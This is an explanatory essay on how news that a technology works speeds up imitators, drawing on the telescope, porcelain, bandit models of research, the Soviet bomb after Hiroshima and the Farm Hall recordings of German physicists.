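# Existence proofs in technology: how knowing that something works speeds up its imitators

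## What does a demonstration tell a rival, and what does it leave out?

When a company, laboratory or government gets a new technology to work, its rivals usually learn of the success well before they learn the method. A demonstration is any event or announcement that shows others a technology works, such as the use of a weapon or the release of a product. An existence proof is a demonstration considered only as evidence that the thing can be done. Since 1945 physicists, and more recently the head of a leading AI company, have argued that such evidence removes much of a rival's uncertainty, so imitators arrive sooner than they otherwise would. The telescope and porcelain show how much the results can differ.

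The first firm date in the telescope's history is 25 September 1608, according to Museo Galileo's *News about Early Spyglasses*. On that day Hans Lipperhey, a spectacle-maker in Middelburg, asked the States General of the Netherlands for the exclusive right to make an instrument that enlarged distant objects. Galileo Galilei wrote in *The Assayer* (1623) that he was in Venice in 1609 when he heard that a Fleming had presented Count Maurice of Nassau with a glass that made faraway things look near. He was told nothing else. By his account, he went home to Padua, solved the problem the first night, built an instrument the next day, and about a week later had a better one to show in Venice.

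By contrast, Europeans took centuries to learn how to make porcelain, even though they had finished pieces to study. Chinese porcelain had reached European collections by the fourteenth century, and from the sixteenth century Portuguese and then Dutch ships brought it in by the thousand pieces. Princes collected it, and potters could break it and examine the fracture. A Medici workshop in Florence managed only an imitation in the 1570s. Johann Friedrich Böttger and Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus, working in Dresden for the ruler of Saxony, were the first Europeans to make true hard porcelain, in 1708, and the factory at Meissen followed in 1710.

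### Four kinds of knowledge

Galileo and the potters both had feasibility knowledge, meaning they knew that the thing could be done. The potters' knowledge was stronger because they owned the product, while Galileo had only heard a rumour.

Galileo had direction knowledge, meaning knowledge of which general approach works, and the potters did not. He knew from the rumour that a glass was involved, and because he was familiar with spectacle lenses, he had few kinds to consider. He reasoned that a flat pane changes nothing, a concave lens makes things smaller, and a convex lens makes them larger but blurred, so no single glass would do. Adding a flat pane to either lens would gain nothing. That left a convex lens with a concave one, which worked, and the whole search took no more than an evening. He passed over two convex lenses, which also make a telescope, though one that turns the image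 upside down.

Examining a porcelain cup reveals much less about how it was made. The Chinese mixed kaolin, a white clay, with a rock that melts in the kiln and binds the clay, then fired the mixture at around 1,300 °C or above. Some European writers supposed that the Chinese buried crushed shells for decades. Craftsmen took the translucency as a sign of glass, so the Florentine imitation contained glassy material.

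Design knowledge, the level below direction, is the specific method, parameters or recipe. For porcelain, it is the proportions of clay and rock and how to fire them; for a telescope, it is the curvature of the lenses and the distance between them. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice or personal contact and find hard to write down, such as judging a kiln by eye or grinding a lens accurately.

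Both kinds also mattered for the telescope once the goal was more than a toy. Galileo's first spyglass magnified about three times, and the instrument he turned on Jupiter in 1610 about twenty. Zik and Hon (2017), in *History of science and science combined*, point out that he never disclosed how he made this improvement; the traditional view credits the systematic experience of northern Italian artisans and men of science. By then every astronomer in Europe could know that a telescope was possible and roughly what was in it. That made a weak telescope easy to copy, but it did not give astronomers one good enough to check Galileo's discoveries. The historian Stillman Drake noted, in remarks reviewed in *Replication or Monopoly*, that good astronomers had trouble corroborating Galileo because suitable telescopes were hard to come by in 1610.

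Porcelain shows how much a rival can gain by hiring people who already know the process. A rival factory opened in Vienna in 1718, hired workmen away from Meissen, and was making hard porcelain by the following year. Those few workmen helped Vienna more than centuries of owning porcelain had helped Europe's potters.

Feasibility also depends on conditions that a rival may not share. A Chinese bowl in a Saxon palace proved that Chinese potters could make porcelain from Chinese clay in Chinese kilns, but not that a Saxon could make it from Saxon clay at a price his ruler would pay. The same uncertainty arises whenever the leader has means that the rival lacks.

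### What changes besides knowledge

A demonstration can also change how much a rival wants to build the thing, and Galileo thought that news of the telescope had affected him only in this way. The Jesuit astronomer Orazio Grassi, writing as "Lothario Sarsi", had called the telescope Galileo's foster child. In his reply, Galileo addressed the objection that knowing the goal was achievable must have helped him. He conceded that the news had given him "the will to apply my mind" to the problem, which he might otherwise never have considered, but he denied that it could make the invention any easier. He challenged those who thought foreknowledge helped so much to build two devices reported in histories, Archytas's flying dove and the mirror Archimedes used to set fires at a distance.

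Galileo's argument is good, but he was defending his credit fourteen years after the event, and his story had become tidier. In his own account of 1610, quoted in the Edward Worth Library's *Galileo and the Telescope*, a letter from Paris confirmed the report a few days later and "caused me to apply myself wholeheartedly" to finding the means. His friend Paolo Sarpi had received a newsletter about the device in November 1608 and shared its contents with him, so Galileo may have known of the idea for some time before the single night in Padua. His published reasoning also depends a little on what he denied. Eliminating every combination but one gives the answer only if some combination works, and he had that assurance from the Dutch. The stories of the dove and the mirror are of doubtful truth and give no direction for building either, so failing to build them is weak evidence about the value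 of a true report.

Still, he was right to separate will from knowledge. Will includes the value a rival sees in the technology, the urgency it feels, and the money its backers release. Galileo had reason to see value, since a count had received the Dutch glass as a gift, and after Galileo presented his own instrument to the Doge, Venice gave him his professorship for life and doubled his salary. Thorfin Hogness, who had directed the chemistry division of the wartime Metallurgical Laboratory, combined knowledge and will in the University of Chicago Magazine in late 1945. After Hiroshima, he wrote, every power on earth knew that a bomb "can be done and must be done". The first half of that phrase is knowledge of feasibility, while the second could move a government to act even if its physicists had never doubted that a bomb could be built.

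### The claim as its supporters put it

A group of bomb-project veterans calling themselves the Atomic Scientists of Chicago gave one of the earliest statements on this question, which Time's *Heads Up* printed in the autumn of 1945. They said the "greatest secret" about the bomb had been "the fact that it was possible to develop it successfully". They expected other countries to have bombs in two to five years, compared with the three the Americans had needed to get from laboratory to battlefield. But they also based that forecast on what they called the "most essential secret", the road that development had to take, which the US government had itself described in the Smyth report, its official account of the project. By the scientists' account, rivals learned both secrets within days of each other, so the forecast doesn't show how much each one helped.

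Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, compared science to codebreaking, where the most useful thing to know is that the message is not gibberish. He made the comparison in *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of his book *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954). A scientist who attacks a problem that he knows to have an answer, he wrote, is already "some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer". Wiener gave no calculation for the figure, and he mocked the American belief in a national "know-how" that others could not match. Two of his own examples count against this claim. He wrote that Renaissance Venice had emigrant artisans murdered to protect its monopoly of certain crafts, a policy that makes sense only if the artisans took the craft with them. And during the war, three secret projects each had to work out the same mathematical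 result because none could see the others' papers. The people were able and the problem was solvable, but the lack of design knowledge still delayed them by six months to a year, probably more, by Wiener's estimate.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has applied the idea to AI. In *Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison* (2026), recorded at a conference of the payments company Stripe, he was asked why AI coding models had suddenly begun to work so well. He said OpenAI too had wondered why several developers reached that point at about the same time. He listed better reasoning, feedback from users and enough data, then added that "once you know something's possible, it's much easier to go do it", and to do it "with vigor". Thequalification "with vigor" is close to Galileo's position. Altman had gone further in a post on X in December 2024, writing that it is relatively easy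 to copy something you know works and extremely hard to do something new and risky when you don't know whether it will. That contrast involves more than knowing that something is feasible, because a copyist normally has the product in front of him and can learn from it which direction to take, and sometimes how to design his own.

### Four premises

For the bare existence proof to bring a rival's success forward, four things have to be true.

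1. *The rival was in doubt.* Papers from before the news can falsify this, if they show that the rival's experts already took success for granted. Galileo is an awkward case here, since by his own account he had not doubted the telescope. He had never considered it. A demonstration can put a question on the table as well as answer it.

2. *The doubt was holding the rival back.* A project may doubt and yet proceed at full speed, or may be short of money, ore or staff and so go no faster once the doubt is gone. The premise fails if budgets, staffing and plans stay as they were after the news. It also fails if they change for some other reason, such as fear of the leader.

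3. *The rival believed the demonstration.* It fails if the rival took the report for a bluff or a mistake, or came to accept it only after its own work had settled the matter. Galileo in his 1610 account set to work after a second report, and he was dealing with a gadget that cost a few coins to try.

4. *The remaining obstacles were small enough to overcome.* A rival that is convinced, willing and well funded, and still fails for as long as anyone cares to wait, falsifies this one. Europe's potters did so for generations.

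Enthusiasts tend to assume the fourth premise, but how small is "small enough" depends on the rival. A problem that one laboratory can solve in a year may be out of reach for another with the same news and half the equipment.

### Catch-up time and time saved

Catch-up time is the time between the leader's first success and a rival's equivalent success. Historians can usually date both ends. From Lipperhey's patent application to Galileo's first instrument it was under a year. But the claim about existence proofs concerns a different quantity, the time saved:

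time saved = (catch-up time without the demonstration) − (catch-up time with it)

Only the second term describes something that actually happened. The first is a counterfactual, how long the rival would have taken without the news, so it has to be argued for. Suppose a rival succeeds four years after the leader. If it would have taken five years without the news, the news saved one year. If it would have taken twelve, the news saved eight, and if it would have taken four anyway, the news saved nothing. The difference can even be negative, when a rival gives up on hearing that it has lost or copies a leader's needlessly slow approach.

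A short catch-up time is weak evidence that a demonstration sped up its imitators. According to Museo Galileo, within weeks of Lipperhey's patent application for the telescope, the States General heard that Sacharias Janssen had an entirely similar instrument, and then Jacob Metius of Alkmaar applied for a patent too. They may have copied Lipperhey. Or spectacle-makers all over the Netherlands may by then have had lenses good enough to discover the effect by accident, in which case Europe would have had telescopes by about 1610 without him, and his example saved very little time. Altman's observation about coding models could be explained in the same two ways. Several developers who crossed a threshold together may have learned from one another, or they may have benefited from the same growth in data and model size.

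A long catch-up time also doesn't prove that a demonstration helped little. Europe took centuries to match Chinese porcelain, but without the Chinese pieces, a Saxon prince might not have thought to imprison an alchemist until he produced porcelain. Seeing a working example could have saved more time for porcelain than for the telescope, even though catching up took hundreds of times longer.

Any estimate of the time a demonstration saves a rival also needs to specify what would have happened without it. Hogness, in the University of Chicago Magazine, recalled that some of the bomb project's scientists had wanted to leave the weapon unused and untested because they thought other countries would assume the project had failed and not try it themselves. Their opponents answered that the secret could not be kept, and that somebody would have to account to the public for two billion dollars. A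 rival would take a different amount of time to catch up if it saw an expensive project end in silence, heard a leak a year later, or heard nothing at all, so the estimate of time saved depends on which case is used for comparison.

Some evidence can narrow estimates of how much a rival gained from knowing that something could be done. Plans and budgets from before the news show where the rival was already heading, and inventors who succeeded without hearing of the leader's success show how close others were to the same result. The estimate also has to exclude the effects of anything else that reached the rival in the meantime, such as published reports, stolen drawings, hired staff or cheaper equipment.

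## How much time can knowing that it is possible save?

There is no record of how long a rival would have taken without the news, but a simple model can estimate it. Suppose a firm wants to build something and believes it is feasible with probability p. If it is feasible, work on it succeeds at a rate of r per year; otherwise, it never succeeds. Work costs c per year, and success brings a one-time payoff of V. In the terms used by Besanko, Tong and Wu (2018) in *Subsidizing research programs with "if" and "when" uncertainty*, p measures the "if" uncertainty and r governs the "when" uncertainty. A bare existence proof raises p to 1 but leaves r unchanged.

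### How belief falls, and when the firm quits

In this example, r = 0.2, so a feasible project needs five years of work on average, with c = 1 and V = 10 in any currency. The firm starts at p = 0.7. Among a hundred such firms, each with its own project, seventy have feasible projects and thirty have hopeless ones, but nobody can tell which. After a year, about 13 firms have succeeded, leaving 57 feasible projects and the same 30 hopeless ones. A firm still at work should therefore lower its belief that its project is feasible to 57 in 87, or 66%. After 4.2 years, only 30 feasible projects remain unfinished alongside the 30 hopeless ones, and that belief has fallen to a half.

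In general, a feasible project has still yielded nothing after t years with probability exp(−rt), and Bayes' rule then gives the firm's belief:

p(t) = p·exp(−rt) / [p·exp(−rt) + 1 − p]

The numerator is the chance that the technology is feasible but the firm has failed so far. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that the technology is not feasible.

At time t, the firm pays c per year for an expected return of p(t)·r·V per year. It breaks even when its belief p(t) equals c/(rV), which here is 1/(0.2 × 10) = 0.5. Below that, work loses money on average, and the expected loss per year grows as the firm continues without success, because its belief keeps falling. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Contests for Experimentation*, derive the same threshold for a project with a single prize and no discounting. With a stopping belief of 0.5, the firm works for (1/r)·ln[p/(1 − p)] years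 before quitting, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Starting belief | Years of work before quitting | Chance of success by then, if feasible | Average time saved by a demonstration at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0% | 15.1 years |
| 0.7 | 4.2 | 57% | 4.7 years |
| 0.95 | 14.7 | 95% | 0.1 years |

A firm that quits never succeeds, so its catch-up time is infinite. The last column therefore counts any firm that hasn't succeeded after twenty years as having taken twenty. This cap is arbitrary, and a longer one would raise all three figures but keep them in the same order. The figures also depend on the technology being feasible, as it must be if the demonstration is genuine.

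### What the news does to each firm

If the firm believes a demonstration, p rises to 1. The expected return on work is then 2 per year against a cost of 1. That return doesn't fall however long the firm goes without a success, so the firm never quits.

The firm at 0.3 had no project, and now that it knows the technology is possible, it has one that should take five years. At 0.7 the effect depends on luck. In 57% of cases the firm would have succeeded before giving up, and the news saves it no time, because r is unchanged and success comes on the same day. In the other 43% it would have abandoned something that worked. The firm at 0.95 would have given up wrongly only about one time in twenty, so the average saving is less than six weeks.

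So in this model a demonstration saves time only by getting a project started, restarted or kept alive, never by making anyone work faster. Suppose the leader announces its success in year ten. A firm that began at 0.7 and found nothing has been idle for almost six years and goes back to work, while one that began at 0.95 is still working and continues as before.

That result depends on effort being all or nothing. A firm that can hire a second team, and that loses something by being late, may run one team while it is in doubt and add the second once it is sure, which would cut the expected wait from five years to two and a half. Knowing that the technology is possible would then save time even for a rival already working on it.

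### Slot machines that may never pay

Economists call this kind of problem an exponential bandit, after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine, and the exponential distribution of the waiting time. The standard version comes from *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005). Each player divides effort between a safe machine with a known payoff and a risky one that either pays out at random times or never pays at all. The players' belief that the risky machine can pay falls gradually while nothing happens and jumps to 1 at the first payout. One of the paper's examples is oil companies exploring a virgin site, where the first good strike brings everyone else to drill. Players can also abandon a machine that would have paid, as the unlucky 43% above did.

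People seem to quit sooner than they should. In a laboratory experiment using the one-player version, Hudja and Woods (2024), in *Exploration versus exploitation*, found that volunteers typically explored less than the theory predicts and adjusted too little to the starting odds. Funding may also end too early. Bergemann and Hege (2005), in *The Financing of Innovation*, show in a model of entrepreneurs and their backers that funding for an uncertain project stops before the efficient time. If real firms behave like this, they abandon more feasible projects than the table shows, so a demonstration can save more of them.

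A better team needs less encouragement to start, but it may also quit sooner because it learns more from each year of failure. Raising r from 0.2 to 1 lowers the stopping belief to 0.1, so even a firm with a belief of 0.3 starts without any news. At p = 0.7, the better firm quits after 3.0 years and the weaker one after 4.2, though by the time the better firm quits, it would have had a 95% chance of succeeding if success were possible. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*, found the same pattern in a model with separate periods, where the efficient search may be longer for either the better or the weaker worker. A strong laboratory that dropped a problem quickly may therefore have tested it more thoroughly than a weak one that worked on it for years.

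Doubtful investors give up sooner when results are slow to arrive. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) studies races in which an experiment's outcome arrives only after a delay, and it opens with the search for planets around other stars. Teams had been looking since the 1970s. Michel Mayor began developing a new spectrograph in 1990, and he and his student Didier Queloz announced the first find in 1995. In the paper's model, a delay raises the belief an investor needs, because the cost comes now and the reward comes later. With a five-year delay and a 5% discount rate, the threshold in the example above rises from 0.5 to 0.64. A firm starting at 0.7 would then pay for only 1.3 years' worth of work in total. News that somebody has succeeded could therefore rescue many projects that would have continued without it if results had come faster.

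Rivals can also learn from the absence of news. Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, consider two firms that would each announce an early success. While neither does, their belief that the project can work falls twice as fast as it would for a firm alone, since each firm adds the other's failure to its own. Two firms that start with a belief of 0.7 would each quit after 2.1 years. Some of the bomb scientists Hogness remembered were counting on this effect when they wanted the weapon left unused. It works only on a rival who knows that the leader has tried and who thinks a success would have become known.

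### Knowing which way to go

So far "feasible" has meant that steady work will eventually succeed, but often the difficulty is that there are many approaches to try. Suppose there are sixteen equally likely approaches, exactly one works, and each takes a year to test. A firm that knows only that one of them works, and tests them one at a time, will take 8.5 years on average to find it (the mean of the numbers from 1 to 16), while a firm that knows which one works will take a year.

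For a firm already committed to trying all sixteen approaches, knowing which one works saves 7.5 years. Knowing only that one of them works saves nothing, because the firm would have gone through the same list in the same order. Knowing that the answer is among a particular eight cuts the expected wait to 4.5 years, and narrowing it to four cuts the wait to 2.5. Wiener's "fifty per cent" is about what one such halving saves, but he was crediting the bare knowledge that an answer exists.

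Knowing that something is feasible can still determine whether a firm starts searching. If the cost is still 1 per year and the prize 10, but the firm is only 90% sure that one of the sixteen approaches works, it expects 9 from the prize. The search costs 8.5 on average if one of them works and 16 if none does, for an expected cost of 9.25, so the firm doesn't start. An existence proof raises the expected prize to 10 and lowers the expected cost to 8.5, which makes the search worthwhile. But a tip about which approach to try would also have been enough. If the firm learned that only approach seven had any chance of working, it could test that approach in one year at a cost of 1.

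Most demonstrations, like the rumour that reached Galileo, give some hint of how to do something as well as showing that it can be done, so a rival's quick success may owe more to the hint than to knowing that it was possible.

Data from real laboratories suggest how much better direction can help. *Navigating the Exploitation-Exploration Tradeoff* (Zhuo, 2025) analysed nearly a million experimental trials by American laboratories that were working out the shapes of protein molecules between 2000 and 2015. Nobody doubted that protein structures could be found, but the laboratories had difficulty choosing among more than 300,000 projects, and 98% of trials failed. In Zhuo's simulations, perfect information about each project's prospects would have nearly doubled the laboratories' cumulative rewards. This gain is large, but much smaller than the eight-and-a-half-fold speed-up in the toy example.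 The laboratories were already learning from similar molecules, and they would still have had to run the trials even if they had known each project's odds. The estimate also covers rewards over a fixed period, so it can't be converted directly into years saved.

When several rivals hear that something is possible, they may all search in the same places. Matros and Smirnov (2016) model two treasure hunters on an island who know the treasure exists and what it is worth, but not where it is. If they can't coordinate, they duplicate so much digging that the effort uses up the treasure's whole value. Seeing what rivals have tried helps a searcher decide where to look, even before anyone has succeeded. *Rivals' Search for Buried Treasure* (Chatterjee and Evans, 2004) models two firms that choose between two projects while watching each other's past choices. The search is efficient if the projects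 differ only in how likely each is to be the right one. If they also differ in cost, the firms may duplicate each other too much or too little.

### Where the model is weak

The fixed success rate is probably the worst assumption. In this model, a firm that has failed for ten years is no closer to success than on its first day, whereas real projects accumulate skill and equipment. Tools also improve for everybody. If better instruments raise r by 5% a year, r passes one third after about ten and a half years, and the sceptical firm at 0.3 becomes willing to begin without any demonstration. The news would then have brought its start forward by about a decade, whereas with a fixed r the firm would never have started without it.

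The model also assumes that the rival fully believes the demonstration and takes it as proof that its own project can work. The rival may hesitate because some reports are false, but even a true report may not apply to its project. Keller and colleagues assume that the risky machines are good for all players or bad for all, but a Saxon potter working with Saxon clay had no good reason to assume this. Suppose the firm at 0.3 accepts the news but thinks its own version has only an 80% chance of working. It will now start, and will give up after 6.9 years without success. If its version is feasible, it has a 75% chance of succeeding by then. Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, survey models that relax the assumption in other ways. In some, a breakthrough is only suggestive evidence. In another, two hypotheses exclude each other, as when a disease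 is either bacterial or viral, so one team's success is bad news for a team pursuing the alternative.

The third assumption is that the prize stays the same, although a leader's success can shrink what is left for whoever comes second. If V fell below 5 in this example, even a firm certain of feasibility would stay out. The news could also raise V. If V rose from 10 to 17, the firm that put the chance of feasibility at 0.3 would start work without changing that estimate.

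An outsider who sees that firm start can't tell which of the two happened, because nobody publishes p. But if a rival was already spending freely before the news, its belief must have been above its threshold, so an existence proof could save it time only by keeping it from quitting later or persuading it to spend more.

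## What did the news of Hiroshima give Soviet and German physicists?

The Soviet Union already had an atomic bomb project when the Americans destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Its physicists exploded their first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test in July 1945. How much longer they would have taken without the news depends on what Stalin and his physicists already believed, how hard they were working, and what other information was reaching them.

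### What Moscow knew before Hiroshima

Soviet physicists had been thinking about a bomb since 1939, when they learned of nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. David Holloway, the historian who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, described their early work in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview*, recorded in 2018. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that a bomb would need a surprisingly small amount of material. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, had reached the same conclusion the year before. Both pairs started from a paper Peierls had published openly. The German invasion in June 1941 stopped the Soviet work before Zeldovich and Khariton could publish their calculation.

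Another Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov, noticed that American journals had stopped carrying new work on nuclear physics, concluded correctly that the Americans had a secret project, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet one, according to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books. He had reason to notice the gap, because no American had responded to an important discovery about uranium that he and a colleague had made. Igor Golovin, who later worked with the head of the Soviet project, called this silence "one of the foundations" of the Soviet belief in an American bomb, in a remark quoted by JF Ptak Science Books. The historian Michael Gordin makes the general point that knowing something is off limits can be as useful as knowing what it is, in a line quoted in *Red Cloud at Dawn*, a Shepherd Express review of his book on the period.

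Still, Flerov could infer from the silence only that the Americans thought a bomb was worth attempting, not that they would succeed. The reviewer doubts that his letter would have made a difference by itself.

Better evidence had reached Moscow six months earlier. In July 1941 a British committee of physicists, code-named MAUD, had reported that a bomb was possible and might take two or three years. John Cairncross, a Soviet agent, obtained the report, and it was in Moscow by October. Nobody there acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap because his British agents' material seemed too good. The Americans also had a copy, but according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), the head of their uranium programme filed it away without showing it to his scientists, until a physicist from the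 British project flew over to ask about it.

In September 1942 Stalin signed an order for a project to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. Igor Kurchatov, who soon took charge of it, read the MAUD report that autumn and told the government, in Holloway's paraphrase, that the bomb was "much more feasible than we had thought". In *Bomb Geographies*, Högselius and Klüppelberg also credit wartime intelligence with overturning the earlier Soviet assumption that such a weapon was a long way off. So Kurchatov, the project's most important physicist, had lost much of his doubt by the end of 1942, almost three years before Hiroshima.

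Yet the project stayed small. Ord puts it at about twenty scientists and thirty support staff in 1943. Holloway estimates that it had perhaps a thousand people in early 1945. In May of that year, Kurchatov and Beria were asking for only 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory.

Meanwhile, spies were sending Moscow far more than proof that a bomb could work. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of the spies in the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, cites a count of about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two spies separately gave Moscow the design of the plutonium bomb, the type the Americans later dropped on Nagasaki. Agents also reported that the Americans would test it around 10 July 1945, which was within a week of the actual date.

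### What changed in August 1945

At the Potsdam conference in late July, President Harry Truman told Stalin that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force. Accounts of Stalin's response differ. Truman remembered him saying he hoped the United States would use it on Japan, the British foreign secretary remembered him saying thank you, and Stalin's interpreter remembered a nod. Three members of the Soviet delegation wrote in their memoirs that Stalin then spoke of speeding up the Soviet project. But Holloway finds no sign that Stalin changed any plans before Hiroshima, including the date for attacking Japan. After the bombing, he moved that date forward by two days.

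On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, Stalin signed a decree creating a Special Committee of nine people, two of them scientists, and a new directorate to run the factories. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense, although the country had just lost 26 or 27 million people in the war. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people.

Hiroshima therefore met the second of the four premises, that doubt was holding the rival back, in an unexpected way. The doubt that mattered in 1945 was Stalin's, and it may not have been about physics. He learned on the same day that the bomb worked, that it was more powerful than his agents had predicted, and that his main rival would use it on a city. He never explained which of these moved him. In the terms of the search model, p and V rose together, so we can't tell from the decree of 20 August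 which one prompted it.

The explosion also made the stolen papers more useful. Before August, Beria had to consider that the Americans might be feeding him a design that would not work. Afterwards he had two matching descriptions of a bomb that had gone off. Stalin decided to follow the American route as closely as possible because he thought it the "fastest" and the "most reliable", according to Gordin's book, as quoted in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov had copied the American design because they were under pressure to work quickly.

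Espionage is another explanation for the Soviet success, and it certainly accounts for the bomb's design. But Hiroshima also made the spies' reports more useful, because it gave a suspicious government grounds to trust them. Beria was still suspicious shortly after the 1949 test, when he drove over to a physicist who had watched the American tests of 1946 as an invited observer and asked him whether the Soviet explosion had looked the same.

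In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get enough uranium, and neither the news of Hiroshima nor its spies could supply any. A Soviet search party in Germany found a hundred tons of uranium oxide, which Kurchatov reckoned saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. American troops had already removed about a thousand tons from an area due to pass to the Soviets. Soviet prospectors did not find large deposits in the mountains of eastern Germany until 1946. In 1951, about half of the project's 600,000 people were mining uranium or looking for it.

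Kurchatov had promised a bomb for 1947. Trouble with plutonium production, including a reactor that he had to shut down for a year, pushed the date back to 1949. His physicists had a working design for that whole time, so the Soviet project spent most of the four years after Hiroshima obtaining ore and building reactors and factories. The news of Hiroshima saved time mainly by getting that construction started in 1945 on an enormous scale.

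It is unclear how much time the Soviet Union saved. Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have gone ahead without the intelligence, though more slowly, and *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes the gain from spying as slight and the Soviet Union as capable of a bomb within a few years anyway. The effect of Hiroshima is harder to estimate, because Stalin's agents would probably have told him of a successful American test even if Truman had never used the bomb. That news might have moved Stalin to act a few months later than Hiroshima did, or it might have prompted little action, as the MAUD report had.

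### The American argument about the secret

In the United States, people argued over what there was to hide. Both sides accepted that Soviet physicists now knew a bomb was possible, but they disagreed about how large the remaining obstacles were. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, told a public meeting in December 1945 that the bomb was a problem for Americans' grandchildren. He thought the main obstacles were in engineering, where he considered the Soviet Union weak, and believed the United States and its allies had secured most of the world's uranium.

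The Smyth Report gave the physicists something definite to argue about. It was the official account of how the project made the bomb, written by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Groves released it within a week of Hiroshima, on 11 August by some accounts and on 12 August according to Arms Control Wonk's *The Smyth Report* (2011). His officials thought that citizens of a democracy ought to know about such a weapon, and that the Soviets could probably find out most of the contents anyway. They also wanted a single authorised text to show tens of thousands of former employees what they could and could not discuss.

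Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, explains on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that Groves guarded the details, which this report calls design knowledge, but was relaxed about the big picture, or direction knowledge, including which methods of making bomb material had worked. He expected people to piece that together from the newspapers. Groves's critics replied that the big picture would guide others to the right approach, and that anyone who pursued it would discover the details for themselves.

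Soviet officials read the report closely. They had it translated quickly, and when the American physicist Arnold Kramish checked the Russian edition in 1948, he found a sentence that the Americans had deleted, about an unforeseen problem with their plutonium reactors. The sentence had appeared in the first printing but not in the Princeton edition, which the Russians named as their main source, so Kramish concluded that a Soviet specialist had compared the two. He may have been wrong, because one of Wellerstein's readers later found the sentence in the British edition as well. The Russian version also circulated widely. Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn read it over two nights in a labour camp and then, by his own account, lectured on it to a scientific society that the prisoners of Cell 75 had formed in a Moscow jail.

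Gordin judges that, given the circumstances of the late 1940s, Groves's critics were "more right than wrong". He describes the Smyth report as a checklist of problems and as a primer for the thousands of engineers and workers whom the Soviet project drafted. The second use may have mattered more, because Kurchatov could let anyone read the report. He could not tell most of his scientists what the spies had sent, and many of them thought that another Soviet group was working on the same problems. But the Special Committee pursued every known route to bomb material at once, as the Americans had, so a hint about the best one helped it less than it would have helped a poorer country.

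Forecasts of the Soviet bomb show that the existence proof settled little. Some of the forecasts below come from Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, and others from Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010).

| Forecaster | Expected Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| Kurchatov's first schedule | 1947 |
| Atomic Scientists of Chicago, 1945 | 1947 to 1950 |
| Many American scientists | 1952 |
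| US intelligence agencies | 1953 as the likeliest year |
| US Joint Chiefs of Staff | mid to late 1950s |
| Groves | in 20 years |
| Truman | never |
| *Actual test* | *August 1949* |

Gordin points out in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the news of August 1945 showed that such a bomb could be built, and policymakers then became obsessed with how long the next country would take. Estimates ranged from two years to never, even though everyone making them knew that the bomb worked. The Chicago scientists came closest, but they did not know about the spies. If espionage saved the Soviets more than about a year, then without it they would have taken longer than the Chicago group forecast.

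Groves was right that uranium would be scarce and that engineering would cause the delays, as Kurchatov's missed deadlines show. But he treated the supply of ore as fixed. Stalin could put hundreds of thousands of people to work digging for more ore once he had made the bomb his first priority.

### Ten physicists at Farm Hall

The German physicists provide a closer test of the effect of the news alone, because they had no spies in the American project and no laboratory. From July 1945 the British held ten of them at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and recorded their conversations with hidden microphones. The ten included Otto Hahn, the chemist who had discovered fission, and Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist of the German uranium project.

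Shortly before dinner on 6 August, the officer in charge told Hahn that the BBC had announced an atomic bomb. Hahn told the others, and German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* records part of the conversation that followed. Heisenberg did not believe a word of it. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a younger colleague, thought it had nothing to do with uranium. Hahn had not expected a bomb for another twenty years, the same figure that Groves gave for the Soviets. The Germans accepted the news only after the fuller announcement at nine o'clock, and they were soon guessing at the methods. Paul Harteck, a chemist, correctly named one of the methods the Americans had used to prepare their uranium.

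Heisenberg still thought the story might be a bluff when he said that if the Americans had done it with uranium, "we should be able to work it out properly". Late that night he explained the bomb to Hahn. Bernstein and Cassidy's *Bomb Apologetics* credits him with clearly understanding the difference between a bomb and a reactor. He also knew which form of uranium a bomb required, but he used the wrong method to calculate how much, and his answer was far too high. Earlier that day Hahn had reminded him that he used to give a much smaller figure. Heisenberg now admitted that "quite honestly I have never worked it out", because he had never believed that anyone could obtain the pure material. Eight days later, on 14 August, he gave his fellow prisoners a lecture that outlined a proper calculation.

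This looks like the search model applied to one person. Heisenberg had judged one step hopeless, so he had not attempted the calculation that came next. When he learned that the Americans had managed the first step, he did the calculation within days. But it was not very hard for a physicist of his ability. Frisch and Peierls had apparently needed only a few days for theirs in 1940, when nobody had shown that a bomb could work, and they too made a serious error in the amount. The news mostly gave Heisenberg a reason to try.

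The BBC's reports of the explosion's force and the size of the workforce also helped him, as did plenty of free time and a colleague who kept asking awkward questions. He produced a better calculation on paper, which is a small part of what a rival has to do.

The Germans had also never doubted that a bomb was possible in principle. Heisenberg said at Farm Hall that in 1942 he and his colleagues had convinced a minister that they had definite proof it could be done. That June they told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that they would need at least three to five years with the resources at hand. They doubted that Germany could build a bomb during the war, and Hiroshima could not disprove this because it showed only that the United States could.

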